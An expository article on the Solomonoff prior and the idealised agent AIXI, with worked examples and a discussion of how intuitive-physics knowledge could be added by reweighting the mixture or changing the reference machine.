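# The Solomonoff prior in AIXI and whether the agent can be given domain knowledge

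## The Solomonoff prior and the agent AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a world it does not know. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. It starts with every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more probability. As observations come in, it lowers the probability of environments that predicted them badly, sometimes to zero, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the updated probabilities. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. Researchers use it as a definition of ideal behaviour to compare with agents that can run.

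The prediction part of the theory came first. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) traces it to a report that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in November 1960. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to how long an input a universal computer needs to print them. Leonid Levin, writing with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970, supplied the mathematical form that the field now uses. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter added decisions in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Decision theory already covered how to act when the probabilities of the environment are known. Hutter used Solomonoff's prior in place of the unknown probabilities.

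### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Solomonoff's prior needs a particular kind, the monotone Turing machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines it as a machine with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a work tape for calculations. The input and output tapes move in one direction only, so more input can extend the output but cannot change what the machine has already printed. For example, a machine that prints every input bit twice prints 0011 on input 01 and 001111 on input 011.

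A universal monotone machine can imitate every other monotone machine. Its input is a code for the machine to be imitated, followed by that machine's own input. If the code for the bit-doubler is 11010, then the input 1101001 makes the universal machine print 0011. The codes have to be self-delimiting, meaning the machine can detect where a code ends without a marker. There are infinitely many universal machines, with different codes, so a theorist has to pick one as the reference machine. Every program length in the theory is measured on this machine.

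The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine. (Strictly, K uses a different type of universal machine, on which no complete program is the beginning of another, but the difference does not matter here.) Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but the random number has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program has to contain more or less the whole number.

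Kolmogorov complexity also has a conditional version, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as extra input. Suppose an environment repeats one long, irregular sequence forever. Its complexity is high because a program that generates it must contain the sequence. For somebody who already has a copy of the sequence, the conditional complexity is tiny because the program only has to repeat its input.

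No program computes K, which is a serious drawback. To establish that K(x) is exactly 50 bits, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those are still running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever print x. One can only lower the estimate when a shorter program that prints x is found.

### Semimeasures and approximation from below

An ordinary probability measure on binary sequences assigns each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string gets 1, and the probability of x equals the probability of x0 plus the probability of x1, since one of the two has to come next. A semimeasure relaxes both conditions. The empty string may get less than 1, and the rule for continuations becomes

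ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

The gap is the probability that nothing comes next. Consider a machine that reads one random bit. If the bit is 1, it prints 1s forever. If the bit is 0, it prints a single 0 and then keeps running without printing anything more. Here ν(0) = 1/2, while ν(00) and ν(01) are both 0, so half of the probability disappears after the first symbol.

The Solomonoff prior includes programs that stop printing, even though some probability is lost as a result. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that these programs cannot be filtered out because no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures.

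Lower semicomputability is the other technical condition. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program prints a series of estimates that never decrease and that converge to it. The estimates may never reach the value, and there is no way to tell from them how far off they still are. For example, consider the number that equals 1 if a certain machine will ever print a 1, and 0 otherwise. A program can start with the estimate 0, run the machine, and raise the estimate to 1 if the machine prints a 1. The estimate is eventually right, but while it is 0, we can't know whether it will stay there.

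### Two definitions of the prior

Feed the reference machine with the results of fair coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal for x if x no longer appears once one cuts bits off its end. The factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) is just the chance that the coin flips spell out p: a three-bit program comes up one time in eight. To predict, one divides. After x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

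The restriction to minimal programs keeps the total weight finite, which was a problem for Solomonoff at first. If every binary string of length n gets the weight 2^(−n), the strings of each length have a total weight of 1, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. Gács and Vitányi recount that the 1960 report fixed this with an additional shrinking factor. A monotone machine does not need this factor, because the weights of its minimal programs are probabilities of coin flips and add up to at most 1.

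The other definition starts from hypotheses instead of programs. Call a mixture universal if it contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, each with a positive weight w(ν):

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

The weights must be lower semicomputable and sum to at most 1. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. Other choices also qualify. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention listing the semimeasures and giving the i-th one the weight 1/(i(i+1)). These weights depend only on position in the list, and the mixture is still universal.

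M includes random processes, even though each program in its sum prints one fixed sequence. Suppose that a five-bit code makes the reference machine copy its remaining input to the output. Any string of length n then has a program of length 5 + n, which contributes 2^(−5) · 2^(−n) to M. This contribution represents the hypothesis that the sequence is fair coin flips, with a weight of 1/32. Other random processes enter M in the same way, and the two constructions yield exactly the same class of priors.

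Because no term in ξ is negative, ξ(x) is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x). This property is called dominance. With the usual weights, a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe assigns any string at most about a million times the probability that ξ assigns it. Dominance is why the predictions of ξ converge to those of any computable source.

M is lower semicomputable, which means it can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel, a few more steps each time, and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a new minimal program p has printed x. M is neither computable nor a measure, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes. The predictive probability M(xy)/M(x) is even harder to compute, because both M(xy) and M(x) can only be approximated from below, and raising the estimate of M(x) lowers the estimate of the ratio.

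### A prior with four programs

A machine with four programs can illustrate the arithmetic, although it is not universal. Each output bit represents one camera frame and is 1 if a ball is in view and 0 if it is not. The machine reads one of four codes and then prints a sequence of these bits.

| Code | Frames | What happens | Prior | After frames 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111… | The ball stays in view | 1/2 | 2/3 |
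| 10 | 1010… | The ball blinks in and out of existence | 1/4 | 0 |
| 110 | 11001100… | The ball keeps passing behind a screen | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 111 | 11 | The output stops | 1/8 | 1/6 |

All four programs begin with a 1, so M(1) = 1 and the first frame carries no information. The second frame also shows the ball, which rules out the blinking-ball program. The remaining weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, so M(11) = 3/4. Dividing each weight by 3/4 gives the last column.

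Only the program with the ball always in view prints 111, so M(111) = 1/2 and the probability that the third frame is a 1 is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The program with the screen prints 110, so the probability of a 0 is 1/6. The remaining 1/6 belongs to the program that has stopped, so the semimeasure's predictions add up to less than 1. Solomonoff disliked such gaps and argued for rescaling the predictions to add up to 1, which here would turn 2/3 and 1/6 into 4/5 and 1/5.

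The mixture form updates weights by Bayes' rule, so the new weight of ν is w(ν)ν(x)/ξ(x). Before the division by ξ(x), a program that prints one fixed sequence keeps either all of its weight or none, while a probabilistic hypothesis usually loses weight gradually. If "each frame is a coin flip" had been on the list, the two frames would have multiplied its weight by 1/4 before that division.

The blinking ball started with twice the weight of the ball behind the screen. Its code is one bit shorter, and nothing else counted.

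### The agent

So far, the observer has not affected the data, but an agent can do so through its actions. At each time t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts up to that point. A policy π assigns an action to every history.

An environment ν gives the probability of the percepts when the agent takes certain actions, written ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). The double bar separates the percepts from the actions, which are not assigned probabilities. Percepts may depend on past and present actions but not on future ones. For example, a very simple environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes action 1, and 0 otherwise. The universal mixture ξ is now the weighted sum of all lower semicomputable environments, again with 2^(−K(ν)) as the usual weight.

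*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the remaining definitions for the case where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are finitely many actions and percepts. A discount function assigns each time step t a weight γₜ ≥ 0, and the weights have a finite sum. Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. If γₜ = 1/2ᵗ, the current step always has half of the remaining weight Γₜ. If γₜ = 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, the agent has a lifetime of m steps and is indifferent to later rewards.

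The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h, is its expected discounted reward from then on:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) · [γₜ rₜ + Γₜ₊₁ V(π, ν, h aₜ eₜ)],

summed over the possible percepts eₜ, with aₜ the action that π picks after h. (The value is 0 if Γₜ is 0.) Inside the square brackets stand the reward of this step and the value of everything after it. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the environment can stop producing percepts, the lost probability adds nothing to the sum, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0 for ever. One can read it as the agent's death.

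AIXI is a policy with the highest value under ξ after every history. Where two actions tie for the best, either will do. AIξ is the general name for an agent that maximises value under some chosen mixture ξ of environments, and AIXI is the case in which ξ is universal. (Hutter's early papers use both names for the universal agent.)

For a lifetime of m steps without discounting, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step k it takes the action aₖ that maximises

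Σ max … Σ max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

From left to right, each Σ averages over the next percept and each max picks the best action after it, until the lifetime ends. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. The last Σ runs over every program q that prints the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ. The agent needs no separate learning rule, because a program drops out of that sum once it has printed a wrong percept.

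The agent adds up all future rewards. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of chess with a reward only at the end of a won game. An agent that looked only one move ahead would see no reward and play very badly.

### One decision by hand

Take an agent with a lifetime of two steps and no discounting, so that γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, Γ₁ = 2 and Γ₂ = 1. In each step a ball rolls behind a screen. The agent can press a button, which always pays 0.4, or reach behind the screen, which pays 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it is not. The mixture contains two environments:

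- "Persist": the ball is still behind the screen. The program has 3 bits and the weight 1/8.
- "Vanish": the ball ceases to exist once it is out of sight. The program has 2 bits and the weight 1/4.

The weights add up to 3/8. Dividing by that total gives "persist" a probability of 1/3 and "vanish" 2/3.

The calculation starts from the last step. If the agent reached in step one and got the ball, only "persist" is left, and reaching again is worth 1. If it reached and found nothing, only "vanish" is left, and the button is worth 0.4. If it pressed the button in step one, it has learned nothing, so reaching is worth 1/3 and the button is better at 0.4.

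Now for step one:

- Reach: (1/2) · [1/3 · (1 + 1) + 2/3 · (0 + 0.4)] ≈ 0.467
- Press: (1/2) · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

The agent reaches, because reaching has the higher expected reward over two steps. It reveals which environment the agent is in, which helps the agent choose in step two. An agent that cared only about the next reward would press the button, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. AIXI explores exactly when the later reward it expects to gain from the information, under ξ, exceeds the immediate reward it gives up, and it has no special drive to explore beyond that.

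The result depends on the weights. If the program for "persist" were one bit longer, its weight would be 1/16 and its probability 1/5. Reaching would then be worth (1/2) · [1/5 · 2 + 4/5 · 0.4] = 0.36, and the agent would press the button in both steps, even though the rewards and the environments are the same as before.

AIXI's optimality also depends on the prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI under the Solomonoff prior. This does not mean that AIXI gets the highest reward in every environment. Under a different prior, a different agent may have the highest expected reward.

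### Where physics could come in

Neither definition of the prior refers to space, matter or motion. Hutter's 2012 article describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge about our world. A robot with AIXI for a brain would have to learn to see and move from scratch, and without a teacher at the start it would run out of battery. People who build such a system know much more about the place where it will work, for instance that a ball behind a screen is still there.

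In the 2003 introduction, Hutter saw no need to build in such knowledge, because one can present it to the agent in any format during the first few cycles. He added that this model has no sharp boundary between implementation and training. A designer could also change the prior itself to give more weight to environments with solid, persistent objects that move continuously. Such a physics prior would give "persist" more weight than "vanish" before the agent had seen a ball.

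AIXI is by definition the agent whose mixture is universal, and the mixture's usual weights depend only on program length. After adding knowledge of physics, the agent may or may not still meet this definition. In either case, its predictions and actions may differ from those of the original.

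## What the Solomonoff prior assumes

Before adding physics to the Solomonoff prior, a designer has to know what is already in it. Rathmanner and Hutter write that it performs well without any problem-specific assumptions. It does make four general ones:

1. Experience arrives as a sequence of symbols.
2. A computable, or at least semicomputable, process generates the sequence.
3. Every such process has a positive weight.
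4. The weight depends on program length on some reference machine.

### Experience as a sequence of symbols

Solomonoff wrote in 1964 that every problem of inductive inference can be expressed as extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. This includes problems that don't look like that at first, such as sorting pictures into "ball" and "no ball" after seeing some labelled examples. Rathmanner and Hutter turn this problem into a sequence by writing each example picture followed by its label, then adding the new picture and asking for the next symbol. Fitting a curve works the same way, with pairs of numbers in place of labelled pictures.

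This assumption excludes whatever the coding leaves out. If the camera only records whether a ball is in view, no amount of its data will reveal the ball's colour. A position with infinitely many decimal places can only be entered as a rounded number, or digit by digit without end. The designer also picks the format, and a pattern that is easy to describe in one format may need extra code in another to translate it.

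### A computable source

The case for the second assumption starts from the Church-Turing thesis that a Turing machine can calculate anything a precise step-by-step procedure can. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the laws of physics are precise rules, and that every physical system we know of is computable.

Random processes such as coin flips satisfy the assumption if their probabilities are computable. The prior also includes statistical models with unknown quantities. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) constructs a program for any such model that meets certain smoothness conditions. For a model of a bouncing ball with unknown bounciness, the program would use random bits to pick a value for the bounciness, a little more precisely at each step, and further random bits to generate each observation. Its probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2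 of the exact Bayesian calculation, no matter how long the data sequence is.

The Solomonoff prior's class of hypotheses is much wider than some philosophers wanted. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of induction in the mid-twentieth century, would consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Hilary Putnam offered as a counterexample a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. The Solomonoff prior includes it because a short program can test for primes.

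Assuming that sequences are computably generated is still a restriction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that calling the prior universal commits one to the view that we will only ever meet such sequences. The Church-Turing thesis does not establish this, because it is about what people and machines can calculate, and nature may not be subject to the same limit. One would need a physical version of the thesis, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

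### Positive weights and program length

The third assumption goes back to Epicurus's principle that one should keep every explanation that fits the observations. This means the prior cannot rule out such an explanation in advance, so under a universal mixture, the ball vanishing behind the screen can be very improbable at the start but never impossible.

Positive weights solve an old problem with confirming general laws. Suppose a ball comes out from behind a screen on some unknown fraction θ of occasions, and our prior is uniform over values of θ from 0 to 1. The law "the ball always comes out" corresponds to the single point θ = 1, which has probability zero even after the ball has come out a million times. The Solomonoff prior gives θ = 1 a positive weight, and a relatively large one because 1 is a simple number, so each success raises the probability of the law. Rathmanner and Hutter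 use the same reasoning for the claim that all ravens are black.

Since the weights add up to at most 1, some hypotheses must get less weight than others, and the fourth assumption is that only program length determines which. A program that describes a falling ball gets no more weight than one of equal length that matches no known physics.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Putnam published a proof that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Putnam aimed it at Carnap, but it applies to any predictor that a computer can run.

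For any computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p never learns. A simple procedure builds this sequence one bit at a time. If p gives a probability above 1/2 that the next bit is 1, the procedure makes that bit 0. Otherwise it makes the bit 1. It then feeds the new bit to p and repeats. The sequence is computable because the procedure only has to run p and compare numbers. The predictor fails to learn it because p never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.

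Laplace's rule is a simple predictor to try this on. After s ones in n frames, it gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next frame is a one.

| Frame | Probability of a 1 | Actual frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, the blinking ball from the four-program example. Laplace's rule counts ones and ignores their order, so it does no better than a coin flip on one of the simplest patterns. A predictor that detects the alternation would do better on this sequence, but the recipe would produce a different sequence that this predictor handles badly. Adding that sequence to the predictor's list of hypotheses only creates another computable predictor, for which the recipe produces yet another bad sequence.

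A mixture of all computable probability measures, each with a positive weight, learns every computable sequence, but Putnam's argument shows that this mixture cannot be computable. The obstacle is that no algorithm can filter out all the programs that stop producing output, which is also why the prior includes semimeasures.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem because they accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and eventually accept the true one if somebody proposes it. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg answers that this method relies on hypotheses supplied from outside. No algorithm can produce a supply that includes every computable hypothesis. A Bayesian mixture could use the same supply, so the scientists have no advantage over it.

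### Levin's larger class

Levin's solution resembles a standard technique in the theory of computation. No program can list all the computable functions that always return an answer. Suppose one could, and call the functions f₁, f₂ and so on. Then g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from each fₙ at n, so it could not be on the list. If we also allow functions that sometimes run forever, a program can list them all by listing every program. The argument with g then fails, because fₓ(x) may have no value to add 1 to.

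Like the partial computable functions, the semicomputable semimeasures can all be listed by a program. The universal mixture ξ is itself a semicomputable semimeasure and dominates every other one, whereas no computable measure dominates all the computable measures.

Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails because, although a program can approximate ξ(x) from below, no program can do the same for the predictions of ξ. Leike and Hutter first proved this impossibility, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof.

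The predictions of ξ cannot be approximated from below. If they could, a program could approximate the probability that the next bit is a 1 after each of the sequences 1, 11, 111 and so on, running these calculations in parallel until one estimate passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because 111… is computable and ξ learns it. Estimates from below never decrease, so the true probability is also above 1/2. The program then puts a 0 after that sequence, continues with 1s until an estimate passes 1/2 again, adds another 0, and so on forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet ξ gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that ξ learns every computable sequence.

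The predictions of ξ are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can print estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods doesn't help, because Putnam's recipe also works against them if it may consult a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program will halt. The same thing happens at every higher level of uncomputability.

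Anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies. Otherwise, the predictions cannot be computed. Neth (2023) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations of the prior do not always converge. This is a problem for defenders of the prior, who appeal both to the convergence of its different versions as data accumulate and to the existence of computable approximations.

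Assigning probabilities to sentences instead of programs makes the computability problem worse. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. Several existing frameworks give every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The most natural way to weaken these frameworks uses provable sentences, and it gives probabilities that arithmetic can define but no program can compute.

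Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. I think this doesn't undermine the definition of AIXI, since nobody intended to run it. It does raise the question of why one would use semimeasures, which lose probability, when the mixture of computable measures is also uncomputable but loses none. For any program that someone runs as a working system, there is a computable world that it will never learn.

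### Worlds that no program generates

Suppose a box displays a 1 if program number n eventually halts and a 0 if it runs forever, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. No program can print this sequence, so the hypothesis that the box is always right has zero weight in the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter note that adding all uncomputable environments to the mixture would change nothing, because their weights would be zero. This looks like a defect, because a person who had checked many of the box's answers might reasonably come to believe that it is always right, and an agent with the Solomonoff prior never could.

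They reply that if any computable predictor does well in an uncomputable world, the Solomonoff prior does well there too. For example, a coin's bias may be an uncomputable number, as almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are. The prior then gives the true bias no weight. But Laplace's rule is computable and its predictions converge to the true bias, whatever it is, so the Solomonoff prior's predictions do too.

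The guarantee holds even for each individual sequence. Let a predictor's loss on each bit be −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture's total loss can exceed that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. For a weight of 1/1024, that is 10 bits over the whole sequence. He compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that induction may fail but succeeds if any method does.

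Sometimes no computable method succeeds. Suppose Putnam's recipe is applied to M, so that each next bit is one to which M gives probability at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is uncomputable, and M's log loss over the first 1,000 steps is at least 1,000 bits. The predictor with weight 1/1024 must then have a loss of at least 990 bits, about the same as guessing with a coin. So the reply shows that no computable rival would do much better than M, but not that M will do well. It also doesn't raise the probability the agent assigns to the true hypothesis about the box.

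### The argument for Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Rathmanner and Hutter derive a version of it without assuming that simple worlds are more likely. They assume that some program of at most ℓ bits generates the world, and they give every string of ℓ bits the same probability. A program shorter than ℓ bits can be padded at the end with arbitrary bits without changing its output. Shorter programs can be padded in more ways, so they get more probability.

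For the four-program machine and ℓ = 3, there are eight strings. Four start with 0, the code for the ball that stays in view. Two start with 10, the code for the blinking ball, and one each with 110 and 111. Weighting the eight strings equally therefore gives the programs weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as before. In general, a program gets the weight 2^(−length), however large ℓ is. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

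Treating all strings equally can still favor some worlds over others. If the blinking ball had the code 0, half of the strings would belong to it. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a similar difficulty with an urn. Before 1,000 draws, one can treat every possible number of black balls as equally likely, or every possible sequence of draws. The second choice makes 500 black balls enormously more probable than none, because many more sequences contain 500. They hold that the universal prior approximately avoids such conflicts, but one still has to choose the codes.

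Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines a further argument, which is that Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity and are provably reliable, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable. He objects that these predictors can also be expressed as Bayesian mixtures over all semicomputable hypotheses, and any Bayesian mixture converges to the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses. The proof therefore shows that a predictor which assumes a semicomputable source will succeed if the source is semicomputable, and it does not rely on a preference for simplicity.

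In 2026 Sterkenburg added that even the link between weight and length is optional. Feed the reference machines with a biased coin in place of a fair one, and one still gets the same class of priors. On the four-program machine, a coin that lands on 1 two thirds of the time gives these weights:

| Code | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9/27 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 6/27 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 4/27 |
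| 111 | 1/8 | 8/27 |

The code 111 now has more weight than the shorter code 10. With universal machines, such priors are still universal and still learn every computable sequence, because the proof relies on dominance. As Sterkenburg says, it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

I find the objection convincing as far as the proofs go. Any mixture learns the hypotheses with large weights faster. M gives simple environments large weights, so it learns them faster, but this is a point in its favor only if the world is simple by the chosen measure.

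Bayesian updating also favors models with fewer parameters, whatever weights their programs started with. Troiani and Murfet show that the penalty Bayesian statistics puts on extra parameters also applies to programs that encode such models. In the well-behaved case, each extra parameter lowers a model's relative posterior probability by a factor of about √n after n independent observations. Suppose two models of a bouncing ball fit equally well, but one has a single unknown parameter and the other has four. After 1,000 bounces, the first has gained a factor of roughly 30,000 on the second, up to a constant, because the second spread its probability over more possible outcomes.

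### What the prior leaves out

In the four-program example, the code 110 carried the description "the ball keeps passing behind a screen" only for the reader's benefit. The program could be a counter that repeatedly prints two 1s and two 0s. Another program could print the same frames by simulating a room with a screen, a camera and a ball that has a position and a speed. The prior includes both programs, but the counter has far more weight because it is shorter. As long as they print the same frames, the data fit both equally well. Their outputs differ once the agent pulls the screen away, because the simulated ball then stays in view while the counter still prints 0s.

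The programs also have to supply any notion of space. Two neighbouring points in a camera image are symbols some distance apart in the sequence, and a program has to encode the fact that they are neighbours. The prior does not assume persistent objects either, so it does not specify that the 1s before and after a gap come from the same ball. The only causal assumption about AIXI's environments is that percepts cannot depend on future actions.

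Solomonoff meant his methods to go directly from past data to predictions, without explicitly formulating scientific laws. Putnam found it implausible that any rule could do this without using theories. Sterkenburg replies that the theories are present as the hypotheses in the mixture. These include a theory of solid objects, represented by every program that simulates such objects, but its weight depends on how many bits those programs need. A designer may already know that balls persist, but Solomonoff induction does not explicitly account for such background knowledge, which Rathmanner and Hutter count as a problem.

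## How to give the agent prior knowledge

A designer who wants to build in physics first has to decide which physics. The physics prior in this example uses intuitive physics, the expectations about solid objects that people have without studying mechanics:

- Persistence: an object continues to exist when nobody can see it.
- Solidity: two objects cannot be in the same place at the same time.
- Continuity: an object that moves from one place to another passes through the places in between.

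Infants seem to have such expectations. In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped there, which the psychologists took as a sign of surprise. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that adults have an "intuitive physics engine", a rough simulator similar to the software that moves objects in video games. Their model ran noisy simulations of block towers, and its predictions of whether the towers would fall resembled people's judgements.

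### The simulator

The example is a robot with an arm and a fixed camera, facing a table with a ball and a screen. Its simulator, ρ, keeps a list of objects with their shapes, positions and speeds. At each step, ρ moves the arm according to the agent's action, moves every other object a short distance, and pushes apart any objects that overlap. ρ never removes an object from the list, so objects persist.

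An environment in AIXI's sense must produce percepts, which for this robot are camera images and rewards. So besides this list, ρ needs a sensor model that turns the list into an image, and a rule for rewards, such as 1 whenever the arm holds the ball. The sensor model has to include some noise, or a single mispredicted pixel would reduce the weight of ρ to zero.

Suppose the shortest program for ρ is 2,000 bits long, with 600 bits for the laws of motion and 1,400 for everything else. (These figures are invented, and a real simulator would probably need more.) Under the usual weights, ρ then starts with a weight of 2^(−2000).

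### Reweighting

The most direct procedure is to mix the simulator into the prior:

ξ' = qξ + q'ρ.

Leike and Hutter prove a lemma they call "mixing mixtures". Let ξ be a universal mixture, ρ any lower semicomputable environment, and q and q' rational numbers with q > 0, q' ≥ 0 and q + q' ≤ 1. Then ξ' = qξ + q'ρ is also a universal mixture. Since ξ already includes ρ, the weight of ρ in ξ' is q·w(ρ) + q', and the weight of every other environment ν is q·w(ν). These weights are all positive and lower semicomputable, and they add up to at most 1.

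With q = q' = 1/2, the weight of ρ rises from 2^(−2000) to slightly more than 1/2, and every other weight halves. This is equivalent to shortening ρ's program by almost 2,000 bits and lengthening every other program by one bit. In one example, Leike and Hutter give a weight of 0.999 to the added environment and 0.001 to ξ, which is equivalent to lengthening every other program by about ten bits.

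Only ρ gains weight, while the weight of every other environment halves. If the real camera sits a centimetre higher than the one in ρ, the correct simulator is one of those other environments. The designer should therefore leave such quantities adjustable. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, lists as a common way to insert prior information the use of a model with adjustable parameters and a probability distribution over them that reflects past experience. Suppose the size of the ball, its friction and the height of the camera can each take 1,024 values. Then ρ becomes an average over 2^30 simulators, each with a weight of about 2^(−31). The lemma still applies because this average is also lower semicomputable.

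Averaging doesn't help with things the designer never thought of. Suppose a cat sometimes walks across the table. No setting of ρ includes a cat, so ρ loses practically all its weight when the cat appears. The correct hypothesis, which has both solid objects and a cat, needs its own code for solid objects and gets none of the weight that ρ has lost.

### Changing the reference machine

Knowledge built into the reference machine can raise the prior probability of many hypotheses at once. Solomonoff long thought it a serious flaw that his predictions depend on this machine, and he looked for an objective one. When he thought he had found it, he realised that he had no use for it, because it couldn't take into account what people already know. He compares a doctor who diagnoses strictly by the book with one who also relies on experience with patients. As a patient he would choose the second,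 even though as a lawyer he would rather defend the first.

Solomonoff also observes that much scientific knowledge takes the form of definitions. Adding a definition to a programming language shortens every program that uses it.

The physics prior uses a machine V that first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, V runs the old reference machine on the rest of the input. If the bit is 1, V does the same, but with a physics library in memory. The library contains the 600 bits of laws, and programs can call it with a 10-bit code.

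| Program | Old machine | V |
|---|---|---|
| Table with ball and screen (ρ) | 600 + 1,400 = 2,000 bits | 1 + 10 + 1,400 = 1,411 bits |
| The same table with a cat | 600 + 2,400 = 3,000 bits | 1 + 10 + 2,400 = 2,411 bits |
| A program without solid objects | n bits | n + 1 bits |

ρ gains much less than it does under reweighting, but the table with the cat gains as much as ρ, even though the designer never considered cats.

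A different reference machine reproduces the reweighted prior exactly. If the first input bit is 0, it runs the old reference machine on the remaining bits. If the first bit is 1, it runs ρ and uses the remaining bits as coin flips for the noise in the images. Half of all random inputs start with a 1, so this adds 1/2 to the weight of ρ. Each old program becomes one bit longer, which halves its weight.

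Wood and colleagues show how to build such a machine for any universal mixture. Some weights can only be approximated from below, and the machine cannot shorten a code it has already assigned, so it adds another code whenever the estimate rises. For example, if the estimate rises from 1/4 to 3/8, a hypothesis with a two-bit code gets an additional three-bit code. Their proof covers sequences without actions, but to handle actions, the machine for ρ only has to pass them on to whatever it runs.

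One could also build physics into the machine at the lowest level. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes taking the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. This would not help the robot much, because at that level a ball is an enormous number of particles. Özkural accepts that knowledge about larger objects has to be added separately, and gives an identity for doing so:

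P_U₁(x) = P_U(x | m).

Here U₁ is a machine with a lot of knowledge about some domain, U is a machine with none, and m is a memory bank that holds the knowledge.

Özkural does not prove the identity. Going from memory to machine is easy because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, one can hard-code any finite side information into another universal machine. In the other direction, the plain machine needs a few bits to call the memory, so in general the two sides are equal only up to a constant factor.

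The 2026 paper still favors a minimal machine that everybody shares, with each person's knowledge and programming languages kept in their own side information. This makes a prior easier to review, because the reviewer can read the physics library as a separate file instead of searching the machine's instruction set for hidden assumptions.

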